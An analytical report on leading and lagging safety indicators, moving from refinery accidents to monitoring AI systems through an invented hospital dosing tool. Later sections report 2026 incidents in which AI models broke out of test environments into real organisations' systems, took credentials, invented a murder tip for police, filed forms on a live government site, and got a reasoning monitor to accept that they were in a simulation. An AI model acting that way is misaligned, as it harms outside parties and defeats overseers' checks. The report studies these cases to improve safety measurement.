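# Leading and lagging indicators for monitoring the safety of AI systems in organisations

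## What leading and lagging indicators are

A safety indicator is a measure that an organisation tracks over time to judge whether its work is becoming safer or more dangerous. Safety specialists divide these measures into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator, such as the number of workers hurt in a year, changes only after harm has occurred. A leading indicator, such as the share of fire alarms that fail a routine test, can change before harm accumulates. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, traces the terms to economics, where a leading series is one expected to anticipate a turning point. Much of the debate over what the terms mean in safety took place among people who run, regulate and study refineries and chemical plants. Organisations that monitor AI systems inherit both the terms and the disagreement about their meaning.

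### Terms and a running example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that makes 2,000 drug dose recommendations a month, of which 200 are wrong. A doctor can accept or reject each recommendation. Prescribing software blocks any dose above a fixed ceiling, a pharmacist reviews the rest, and a nurse gives the drug.

An adverse event is one that harmed someone or something, such as a patient bleeding after taking ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person or luck. The tenfold dose would be a near miss if the pharmacist noticed and cancelled it, or if nobody noticed and the patient happened to tolerate the drug. The definition should include luck, because an organisation that counts only the errors its staff caught will leave out the ones that came closest to hurting somebody.

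A safeguard is any technical or human measure meant to stop an AI error from causing harm. The dose ceiling and the pharmacist are both safeguards.

A denominator is the number of opportunities for an event, and a count cannot become a rate without one. Two hundred wrong recommendations are an error rate of 10% if the tool made 2,000 recommendations, but only 1% if it made 20,000. The right denominator depends on the event. For the tool's errors it is the number of recommendations, while for the pharmacist's lapses it is the number of wrong doses that reached the pharmacist, which is smaller and much harder to find out.

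One lagging indicator for this hospital is the number of patients harmed per 2,000 recommendations. A leading indicator is the share of deliberately excessive test doses that the software fails to block. The total of 200 errors is not currently an indicator, because staff know only about the errors that somebody notices.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit when a tower overfilled and flammable liquid escaped. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody had repaired them. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes in detail what managers at the site had been measuring before the explosion.

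Meanwhile, the site's injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the refinery presented a "best ever" figure to the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business. The American formula for this rate leaves out deaths. Three workers died at the site in 2004, two of them in a process accident, yet the rate improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus (Hopkins, 2009, *Thinking about process safety indicators*).

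A site with few injuries can still be very dangerous. Most workplace injuries come from what engineers call personal safety hazards, which are falls, trips, crushings and vehicle accidents. Process safety hazards come from the material in the pipes, and include toxic releases, fires and explosions. These can kill many people at once, but they are rare, so they barely affect the injury rate until one happens. A site can therefore keep getting better at preventing falls while its pipework decays.

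The refinery did record a number relevant to explosions. It logged each loss of containment, meaning a leak or spill of hazardous material, and the annual count rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, a 52% increase. CSB classed this as a metric "tracked but not managed". In August 2004 the site's process safety manager warned plant managers that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents had high consequences but were rare.

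Pay partly explains the neglect. Under the workforce bonus scheme, "cost leadership" determined 50% of the payout and safety 10%, and the only safety metric for 2003–2004 was the injury rate. Senior managers had individual performance contracts in which health, safety and environment together typically carried less than 20% of the weight. The safety metrics in those contracts were deaths, injuries, days lost and vehicle accidents, none of which measured process safety. Bonuses had once depended partly on one process measure, the share of process safety action items (repairs and changes that earlier reviews had called for) that staff closed. BP removed it from the formula in 2003. The closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the site's process safety manager blamed the removal.

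The CSB urgently recommended that BP's board set up an independent panel on its safety culture and oversight. The panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported for the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* summarises the panel's recommendations, which include an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety that BP would update periodically. The panel also wrote that relying exclusively or predominantly on lagging indicators was ill-advised and had impaired BP's ability to detect deteriorating conditions.

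Hopkins thinks the panel misdescribed its own evidence here, and he seems to be right. The injury rate was a poor indicator because it measured the wrong hazard, and whether it arrived early or late hardly mattered. The panel wanted BP to adopt a single composite count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, which is a lagging indicator by the panel's own definition. The invented hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it monitored the dosing tool through complaints about patient privacy, which might arrive promptly but would not show whether the doses were right.

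The spill count also shows how slippery the labels are. A spill that hurts nobody comes before the explosion that does, so by the definitions given above a rising spill count was a leading indicator of disaster. The Baker panel filed it under lagging. (One refinery and one explosion cannot show that spill counts predict explosions in general, and the case should not carry that weight.)

### One leading and one lagging indicator for each safeguard

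A year before the panel reported, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guidance with a more structured answer. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), written with the Chemical Industries Association, starts by observing that managers are often surprised by a major accident because they sincerely believed that the controls were working. Controls deteriorate if nobody checks them. Audits can be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, and some only confirm that the right system exists, without checking whether it delivers the safety outcome.

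HSE's remedy is "dual assurance". An organisation lists its critical risk control systems (safeguards in the sense used above), such as inspection and maintenance or permits for dangerous work, and sets one leading and one lagging indicator for each. The leading indicator comes from active monitoring, in which someone routinely checks that the key activities behind the safeguard are happening as intended. The lagging indicator comes from reactive monitoring, in which someone reports and investigates events where the safeguard did not achieve its outcome, whether or not they caused injury or damage.

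This approach is based on the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which HSE takes from the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and a major accident usually happens only when holes in several slices line up, though HSE adds that a single serious hole may be enough. Having two indicators for each safeguard should reveal its weaknesses while the other safeguards are still working.

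At the invented hospital, the leading indicator for the dose ceiling might be the share of excessive test doses that the software blocks in a weekly check, and the lagging indicator might be the number of excessive doses that got past the software in live prescribing. For the pharmacist, the leading indicator might be the share of mistakes deliberately planted in the queue that the pharmacist catches, and the lagging indicator might be the number of wrong doses that the pharmacist approved and a nurse stopped at the bedside.

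Using both indicators is most useful when they give conflicting results. If the ceiling passes every weekly check while excessive doses keep turning up on the wards, the check is testing the wrong thing. For example, it may use adult doses while the failures are in children. With only the leading indicator, the hospital would keep trusting the ceiling, whereas relying on the lagging indicator alone would mean waiting for live failures to reveal gaps in it.

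Mazri sees another advantage in setting indicators for each safeguard separately. A long chain of other causes separates a maintenance schedule from an explosion, so it is hard to show that better maintenance led to fewer explosions. The schedule's link to the condition of the equipment is more direct, so people can test and criticise it. The drawback is that these indicators show each safeguard in isolation. A pharmacist who trusts the dose ceiling may read less carefully, and indicators for the ceiling alone or the pharmacist alone would not reveal why the two had weakened together.

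### Activity done, failures in testing, failures in use

Hopkins found three types of indicator in the HSE guidance, which names only two. He labels them A, B and C.

A Type A indicator measures whether people carried out a safety activity. In a chemical plant, this could be the proportion of alarm tests done on schedule. At an AI developer, it could be the proportion of planned safety evaluations that staff completed before releasing a model.

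Type B indicators measure the failures that this activity uncovers, such as the proportion of alarms that fail when tested or the share of test attacks that get past a model's content filter.

Type C measures failures discovered during ordinary operation, such as when an alarm fails to sound during a real overfilling or a customer gets an output that the filter should have blocked.

HSE sorts these into leading and lagging in three incompatible ways. Its formal definition makes an indicator leading if it identifies holes found "during routine checks" and lagging if an incident revealed them. That covers failures in testing and in use, but not activity done. Most of HSE's worked examples, however, include activity among the leading indicators, such as the percentage of maintenance actions completed on time. Under a third principle, leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators show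 that an outcome was not achieved. Following this principle, HSE offers as a lagging indicator the number of safety-critical alarms that fail "either in use or during testing", which moves failed tests from leading to lagging. The table shows the result, using the hospital's dose ceiling as the example.

| Type | Example: the dose ceiling | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs against outcomes |
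|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Activity done | Share of scheduled tests that staff ran | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures in testing | Share of excessive test doses that got through | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Excessive doses that got through in live prescribing | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Only failures in use keep the same label throughout. Hopkins acknowledges that there is a reason the label for failed tests changes. A failed test comes before any accident, so it is a leading indicator of harm. It also shows that the plant has been running with a broken safeguard for an unknown time, so it is a lagging indicator of that safeguard's failure. Two departments could report the same failed-test figure under opposite headings and each cite HSE in support.

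Whether an indicator measures activity or results matters more than whether it is labelled leading or lagging. A hospital might fall behind on its tests of the dose ceiling while the ceiling works perfectly, or it might run every test on time and find that a third of them fail. Anyone who sees only the completion figure will wrongly think the second situation is safer. Yet the Baker panel's examples of active monitoring were all completion figures, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, and Hopkins remarks that the panel did not mention how often the inspected equipment failed.

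Activity measures are also the easiest to inflate. A manager under pressure to train more people can, in good conscience, shorten the course to raise the number trained. By contrast, someone would have to lie to improve a failure rate without improving the equipment. Hopkins therefore advises extreme care before tying pay to activity measures, and says the first response to a poor figure should be to check whether staff have the resources to do the work.

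The Texas City evidence partly supports both sides of that question. The closure rate for action items fell after it stopped affecting bonuses, which suggests that the bonuses had been raising it, although other pressures on the site were growing in the same years. But CSB also found a "check the box" habit there. Staff had ticked off startup steps that nobody had completed and had recorded an outdated procedure as current. Pay can therefore raise a completion rate, but the rate may still be a poor guide to whether anyone did the work properly. An organisation that reports "100% of model evaluations completed" faces the same risk, because a perfunctory evaluation counts the same as a thorough one.

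### How far upstream to look

Having shown that the labels do not hold together, Hopkins proposes a different test. What matters is whether the events in question happen often enough, in the period of interest, to form a meaningful rate. If they do, a change in the rate is evidence about safety, even when the events are injuries or deaths. If years go by without one, no rate exists, and a single occurrence does not establish that safety has got worse. (The statistics behind this are the subject of the next section.)

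Whether events are frequent enough to show a trend depends on how wide a view one takes, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. A regulator can compute a death rate for a whole industry and try to reduce it, but a single site may go decades without a death, so its managers need to count something more common. The effect is stronger for AI systems because one model may serve thousands of organisations. If every hospital using the dosing tool reported injuries to its supplier, the supplier might see enough of them to plot a trend, but one hospital with 2,000 recommendations a month probably would not.

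Organisations should therefore count harm itself where it happens often enough. Where it is too rare, they should count the nearest event leading to it that happens often enough. Failures in use are preferable to failures in testing, and failures in testing to completed activity, because each step further from harm adds another assumption about how the measure relates to it. Hopkins illustrates the danger of measuring too far from harm with Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners a year were dying at the time. More safety audits would have improved the industry's leading indicators, but nobody could have claimed that safety was better if the death rate had stayed the same.

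Under the rule, the hospital's managers would first try counting patient injuries. If there were too few, they would try wrong doses that reached a patient without causing harm, then wrong doses that a nurse or pharmacist stopped, then excessive doses that got past the ceiling. If those live counts were also too low, they would use test results, and finally the record of completed tests.

The rule needs one amendment for AI systems. In a refinery, frequent events can usually be counted because they are visible, as a spill is. A wrong dose recommendation looks like a right one. The tool's 200 monthly errors are enough for statistical analysis, but the hospital cannot count them unless someone works out the correct dose independently. An AI organisation may therefore have to move further upstream than Hopkins would like, to tests with known answers, because its errors are hard to detect, whereas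 a refinery would do so because it had too few events to count.

Counting also requires a definition. The Baker panel needed a long list to define "fire". Soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted 120-volt switch counted, but a burning rubbish bin in an office did not. Defining "wrong recommendation" would take at least as much care. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a dose is wrong if it is 5% too high, or if two competent doctors would disagree about it.

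Organisations still should not ignore an event just because it happened only once. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, the plant had a cold-temperature incident that should have served as a warning, though it was too unusual and rare to use as an indicator. Hopkins distinguishes warnings, which organisations should seek out and act on individually, from recurring events, whose rates they should track. If the dosing tool once recommends an adult dose for a newborn, the hospital should find out why that day rather than wait for a trend.

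### The dispute over near misses

Sources disagree most openly about whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. In *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, Travers (2016), who helped to write the HSE guidance, reasons from what each safeguard is for. For example, a storage tank may have a gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic cut-off. The filling system is meant to keep the liquid within its normal range, so that the alarm never has to sound. If the level rises above that range, the filling system has already failed, even if the liquid doesn't reach the alarm. On this view, a near miss is the unwanted outcome of a failed safeguard, and it lags that failure. HSE includes near misses in its formal definition of lagging indicators, and CSB gives them as its example of one.

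Travers also worries that people who hear "near miss" tend to feel relieved and move on. He would rename these events "adverse system outcomes" so that organisations investigate them as failures. He suspects that the fashion for leading indicators pushes companies towards obscure measures of little value, and that focused counts of failed safeguards would serve them better.

The opposite view, which Travers says he meets repeatedly, is that a near miss must be a leading indicator because it is a precursor of a major accident. Mazri describes an influential version from the American Petroleum Institute. Its standard API 754 arranges events in four tiers by severity, and on this scheme indicators become more leading as they move down towards the less serious events. (The scheme descends from the accident triangle, the claim that minor and major accidents occur in stable proportions, and whether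 that claim holds is a separate matter.)

The two camps measure from different points. Drawing on Hopkins's later reply to his critics, Mazri separates a relativist reading, in which an indicator leads or lags the failure of a particular safeguard, from an absolutist one, in which it leads or lags a single central event such as a loss of containment. He adds a holistic reading, in which anything that anticipates a change in the organisation's vulnerability is leading. He concludes that the typology is badly built, and that whether an indicator leads or lags depends more on how an organisation uses it than on the indicator itself.

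That conclusion is a fair criticism of the bare labels, but they are still useful when we specify what an indicator leads or lags. Doing so resolves most of the disagreement over near misses, because a near miss is a leading indicator of harm and a lagging indicator of safeguard failure. In the rest of this report, "leading" and "lagging" are relative to harm unless stated otherwise, so a count of near misses is a leading indicator.

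Travers's warning still applies when the terms are used this way. When the pharmacist cancels a tenfold dose, the patient is unhurt, but the tool has produced a dangerous recommendation, the doctor has accepted it and the dose ceiling has failed to block it. A useful record of the event lists the safeguards that failed as well as the one that worked.

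## Why counts of harm arrive too late

Counting harm is slow for two reasons. Several people have to deal with each harm before it is counted, and many harms are never counted. Serious harms are also so rare at any one site that even a complete count can take years to show a change.

### From an error to a count

Suppose that in March the hospital's dosing tool recommends half the right dose of a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The doctor accepts the recommendation. The dose ceiling blocks only doses that are too high, so the prescription goes through, and the pharmacist misses the mistake. A nurse gives the first tablet and the patient goes home with the rest. This is the exposure, and it has not yet harmed the patient. It may never do so, because many people on too low a dose never have a stroke. If this patient doesn't have one, the event will be a near miss that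 nobody notices.

In June, three months after the error, the patient has a stroke. An overdose might have caused a bleed within days, so even at this early step some kinds of error take much longer than others to cause harm.

An ambulance takes the patient to a different hospital, where the doctors have no particular reason to look for a mistake. Strokes are common in people with this condition, which is why the patient was taking the drug. The stroke is recognised as an adverse event only if someone suspects that it was preventable.

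Missed diagnoses are especially likely to disappear at this step. If an AI tool that reads scans overlooks a small tumour, the patient goes home reassured, and a doctor may find the cancer a year later. The doctor will probably assume it grew after the scan, and nobody goes back to check. A follow-up test usually reveals the opposite error, in which the tool reports a tumour that isn't there. A harm count for such a tool would therefore tend to include needless biopsies and omit missed cancers, although missed cancers kill more people.

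Victims outside medicine can also fail to recognise harm. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. One model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so a count that relied on victims' reports would have been zero.

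Suppose a doctor at the second hospital does check the dose and sees that it was too low. The hospital still has to attribute the error to the AI tool. The prescription carries the name of the doctor who signed it, and unless the record also shows where the dose came from, the hospital will file an ordinary prescribing error. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that most electronic health records do not consistently flag decisions that AI informed. Better logging would fix that, but it would show only that a stroke followed a recommendation. Some patients have strokes even on the right dose. Santoro notes that determining whether the AI caused the harm requires a comparison with unassisted care.

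Then somebody has to report it. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) write in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, their plan for a review of such reports, that staff often fail to connect an adverse event with a medical device, do not know how to report one, or work in places where reporting is uncommon. At the time, there was no reporting process specific to AI devices, so reports about them went through the ordinary device channels. Before doing the review, they expected to find poor reporting overall and particularly low reporting rates for indirect harms. The invented stroke shows why this is plausible, since the doctors who discovered the error work at another hospital and have never used the tool.

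Even a filed report may not be included in a total. Kale and colleagues describe public databases in three countries. The American one takes reports from manufacturers, hospitals, patients and others. Australia's has no search term for AI, so a researcher has to search for "software" and read through the results. The British site publishes manufacturers' notices of corrective action, which are not adverse event reports. Anyone who wants to know how many patients AI dosing tools have injured has to count the cases by hand, often from reports that leave out what happened to the patient.

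A harm is counted only if someone recognises it, attributes it to the tool and reports it, so the losses at each step multiply. If half of the remaining harms are lost at each step, the count includes one harm in eight.

### How long a rare harm takes to show

Now suppose that the hospital's count is perfect, with every harm recognised and recorded the same day. Serious harm follows 1 in 20,000 of the tool's recommendations. At 2,000 recommendations a month, that is 0.1 serious harms a month, or one every ten months on average. (The tool makes 200 errors a month, so only about 1 error in 2,000 ends in serious harm. Safeguards stop many of the others, and some would have been harmless anyway.)

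A year without serious harm would not be unusual, even if nothing had improved. The hospital should expect 1.2 serious harms a year, and if they occur independently of each other, the chance of having none in a year is about 30%.

A clean year does provide some information, which statisticians summarise in the "rule of three". If the risk of serious harm per recommendation is $p$, the chance that $n$ recommendations in a row cause none is $(1-p)^n$. The rule finds the value of $p$ at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

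$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 24,000 recommendations without serious harm, the hospital can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in 24,000, or 1 in 8,000. But that limit is two and a half times the true risk of 1 in 20,000. Lowering the limit to the true risk would take 60,000 recommendations without serious harm, or 30 months of use. A tool with that risk would have only a 5% chance of causing no serious harm in that time. A tool therefore has to be much safer than a limit before a clean record is likely to show that it meets the limit.

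Managers usually want to know whether something has changed. Suppose an update triples the risk, from 0.1 serious harms a month to 0.3. The hospital could count the harms over a set period and raise an alarm if the count reached a number that the old tool would reach no more than 5% of the time. Over 30 months, the old tool would cause 3 serious harms on average. It would cause 6 or more about 8% of the time and 7 or more about 3% of the time, so the alarm has to be set at 7. The updated tool would cause 9 on average and would set off the alarm 79% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for shorter periods.

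| Period | Average harms, old tool | Alarm at | Average harms, updated tool | Chance that the alarm detects the tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 48% |
| 30 months | 3 | 7 | 9 | 79% |

After a year, the hospital is about as likely to miss a tripling as to catch it. For a roughly 80% chance of catching it, the hospital must wait about 30 months. By then the updated tool will, on average, have seriously harmed nine patients, six more than the old one would have.

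An event 100 times as frequent as serious harm, perhaps a wrong dose that a nurse stops at the bedside, would happen 10 times a month. If the update triples that rate too, the figures in the bottom row apply to a period 100 times shorter, about nine days. In that time the updated tool would make 600 recommendations and cause 0.09 serious harms on average, so the hospital could probably act before anyone was hurt. This relies on the frequent event rising in proportion to harm and on nurses recording it reliably, and neither is certain.

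The losses described earlier make the comparison worse for harm counts. If only one harm in eight reaches the total, the 30 months become 240, or 20 years. A change in that fraction would also change the count, even if the tool stayed the same. For example, a training course that taught staff to recognise and report three times as many of the tool's harms would triple the count.

### Updates and shared faults

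Few suppliers would leave an AI tool unchanged for 30 months. If the hospital's supplier replaced it every three months, each version would make 6,000 recommendations. A version with triple the usual risk would cause 0.9 serious harms on average before it was replaced, and about 41% of such versions would cause none. The hospital could combine the counts from several versions to get enough events, but that would average the dangerous version's harms with those of the safer ones.

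Anthropic faced this problem with its break-ins. The company later found a fourth, and each of the four involved a different model, so the incidents could not give a rate for any one model. By the time Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026, it was already comparing those models with two newer ones. It had examined the fourth break-in less closely than the others, partly because the model was an early version of an older system that the company had trained rather differently.

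Counts of harm can also suggest a trend that isn't there. In its July post, the company said that only the newest of the three models then involved had stopped once it realised its target was real, which was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers reran that model from various points in the incident, it usually carried on attacking, and the company now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

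Clinical studies of AI tools tend to be too short as well. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies that compared such tools with usual care or with non-AI systems, lasting from about one month to 12 months. Only two specified in advance which safety outcomes they would measure. The safety information in the others was mostly about technical malfunctions or patient-reported side effects. A large study could collect recommendations faster than one hospital does, but if it never defined harm, it is unlikely to detect a rise in something as rare as 1 in 20,000, however many patients it enrols.

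AI systems are updated often, and a bad update can reach every customer on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms only his or her own patients. Suppose 100 hospitals of the same size use the dosing tool and the update triples the risk at all of them, raising their combined total from 10 serious harms a month to 30. If the supplier heard about every harm immediately, it would have enough events to detect the tripling in about nine days, after six extra patients had come to harm. If instead each hospital looked only at its own total and waited the full 30 months, the update would cause about 600 extra serious harms across the network, six at each hospital.

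So pooling reports is very valuable, but it also makes every reporting delay matter more. Another 20 patients are harmed each month that the supplier waits for reports. The main difficulty for a single hospital is that harms are rare, but for a supplier with many customers the bigger problem is how long it takes for a harm to be reported and counted.

### How late one developer found its own incidents

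Anthropic took months to find incidents even though it had detailed records of what its models did in tests. AI developers can keep such records, so they ought to find incidents sooner than hospitals do.

On 21 July 2026 Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days later and had found all three break-ins by the following day. The review eventually covered 141,006 runs. The earliest break-in dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months before anyone looked for it.

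Casar (2026), a US congressman who questioned Anthropic by letter, argued that nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls its review proactive, and it told the victims before they noticed anything. The dates fit both accounts, since Anthropic searched without a complaint from a victim, but only after learning from another company's accident what to look for.

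The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because the AI agents used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated filter selected, and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but these would have missed one of the original three break-ins because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

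In October the company disclosed some less serious incidents. In one, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a Claude model came across an online appeal for tips about an unsolved murder. It invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. The visa applications in that headline came from a test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department site and submitted the form there, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

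| Incident | Occurred (2026) | Anthropic found it | Others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Public, September |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | From April | 24 July | Victims, from 27 July; public, 30 July |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police, 7 October |
| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | US officials, 8 October |

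(The dates of the visa applications follow HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that draws on Anthropic's own post. PJ Media puts the 19 in August 2025, but Hoefer also describes the applications as spread across May and August of this year.)

Only the break-ins were adverse events in the sense used here. The State Department did not process any of the applications, and a spam filter stopped the murder tip, so both were closer to near misses. The tip still went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that.

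The visa applications show that a delay can allow more incidents even when nobody gets hurt. The model submitted one in May and 19 more in August. Spotting the first and cutting off access to the live site could have prevented the other 19. Anthropic had already disabled live internet access for its cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones, but it extended the ban to all its internal evaluations only when it disclosed these incidents.

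The table cannot show whether Anthropic had more incidents than its competitors, because every row concerns a company that searched its own records and published what it found. It does show that a recent total can mislead. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's count of break-ins for the year would have been zero, although at least two had taken place. The count was three a month later and four by September. The added incidents were old ones, so a manager who watched only the total would have seen a sudden deterioration in July, when the company had just started looking.

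### What public databases can show

No single organisation sees many serious harms, but two public collections attempt to gather them from all organisations. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and had been averaging more than 300 a month. Both sets of figures come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

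Both totals are high and have been rising, but they differ by a factor of about ten. The AI Incident Database's 362 incidents a year is about 30 a month. Both projects cover the same world, so most of a gap that large must come from how each one collects and defines incidents. The number of AI incidents in a public database therefore depends partly on the database's methods.

Plotting incident entries by date can also show when incidents were publicised rather than when they happened. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page dates the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic published its account and several days after it found the incident. An entry on the other monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, though its text places the break-ins between April and July.

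In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how much incident data can reveal about risk. They borrowed a method from epidemic surveillance and divided the life of an AI hazard into six phases. They checked the method on autonomous vehicles, which companies in California must report on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers compared the phases they inferred from the AI Incident Database alone with those indicated by the official data.

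The two classifications hardly agreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when two classifications match only as often as expected by chance, was 0.062. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed, so the incident reports contained some useful information that the automated method could not extract. This is one comparison in one industry, and a different statistical method might do better. But vehicles are a favourable case, since crashes are visible and the press reports them. There is little reason to expect incident counts to work better for wrong drug doses.

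The same researchers also looked at deepfakes, which have no official record to check against. Their measure of risk showed one clear shift, in March 2022, and then stayed above its earlier level for 43 months in a row. They concluded that even a reliable signal achieves nothing unless some institution can respond to it.

### The missing denominator

Public incident counts also lack a denominator. Santoro, who advises a project to classify incidents into phases, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more of the failures, reporting more of them, or using twice as much AI. The count would be the same in each case, but each calls for a different response.

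Autonomous vehicles are the exception because regulators know roughly how far the cars have driven, so they can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies and years. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers and vendors do not have to report it. For deepfakes, there is no agreed denominator. It might be the number of files generated, the number of people who saw them or the number of situations in which they could do damage.

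Healthcare has plenty of data, but a harm rate could use any of several denominators. Santoro lists three: every output that an AI system generates, every documented decision in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. The choice greatly changes the rate. The invented dosing tool causes one serious harm per 20,000 recommendations shown to doctors. If it recalculated each dose ten times in the background before showing it, the same harms would come to one per 200,000 outputs. If each patient received four recommendations, they would come to one per 5,000 patients. A supplier could correctly quote the rate per output, and a patients' group could correctly quote the rate per patient, which is 40 times higher.

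Santoro also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a tool that is dangerous for one group. That is a good reason to collect the data, but rare harms take even longer to detect within a single group. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to a minority for whom the update tripled the risk. The hospital would average 0.01 serious harms a month in that group before the update, and the test that took 30 months for all patients would take 300. A single hospital can therefore realistically check for equal treatment only by tracking events that are more frequent than serious harms.

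Unlike the public databases, an organisation can collect its own denominator for its counts of harm. The hospital can log every recommendation its tool makes, but it has to set up the logging in advance because it cannot reconstruct later how many doses the tool recommended or for how many patients.

### Reasons to keep counting harm

Organisations should still count harm. Patients care whether the tool injures them, and without a record of injuries, nobody could test whether the measures further from harm are connected to it.

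Harm counts can also detect a very large change quickly. If an update made the dosing tool 30 times as dangerous, it would cause three serious harms a month. The old tool would cause two or more in only about 0.5% of months, whereas the updated one would do so in about 80%. The hospital would not need 30 months of data to know that something had gone badly wrong. Harm counts would not reveal a moderate deterioration as quickly, and it could still injure a lot of people if many hospitals used the tool.

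The strongest argument may be that harm can reveal dangers that test designers never imagined. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It built such a test after the break-ins. Four incidents were too few to show a trend, but careful investigation of each one produced a new leading indicator.

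Harm counts would be more useful if organisations recorded the date each event happened, the date somebody discovered it and the date the organisation reported it. They can track the gap between the first two dates as a separate measure, which indicates how far back the recent totals are likely to be incomplete. If the hospital typically takes five months to link an injury to the dosing tool, a clean record since the spring update is only weak evidence in July that the update is safe.

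## Near-miss reports

Near misses are far more common than serious harms, so a complete count of them could reveal a dangerous update within days. Hardly any organisation has a complete count, because a near miss injures no patient, often leaves no paperwork, and is counted only if somebody notices and reports it.

### What counts as an AI near miss

Some recent AI errors have turned out harmless because a person stepped in, others because a safeguard worked and others through luck.

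In September 2026 CNN reported that a US military AI system had produced a false nuclear report about weapons components on a Chinese ship. Military aircraft had already taken off when officials noticed the mistake and pulled back. (These details are second-hand, from TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report.)

The safeguard against the false murder tip was the police's spam filter. Presumably nobody designed it with AI agents in mind, so luck played some part too.

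Luck seems to have played a larger part with the 20 visa applications. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the State Department processed none of them, but it learned about them from Anthropic. Its own staff had therefore apparently not spotted them, though a later step such as the visa interview might have stopped them anyway.

Near-miss reports should state how each event was discovered. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, recommends that hospitals record whether a person, an alarm, the patient or chance revealed it. If only chance did, no safeguard worked, and the next patient may be harmed.

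Definitions of incidents and near misses vary considerably. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of reporting schemes in nine safety-critical industries, found no consensus on what an AI "incident" was as of July 2025. Its working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. Hospitals often define near misses more narrowly. The international classifications that As'ad uses separate a near miss from a "no-harm incident", and hospitals also record whether the event reached the patient. Under the broader definition used here, a wrong dose that a patient swallows and tolerates is still a near miss.

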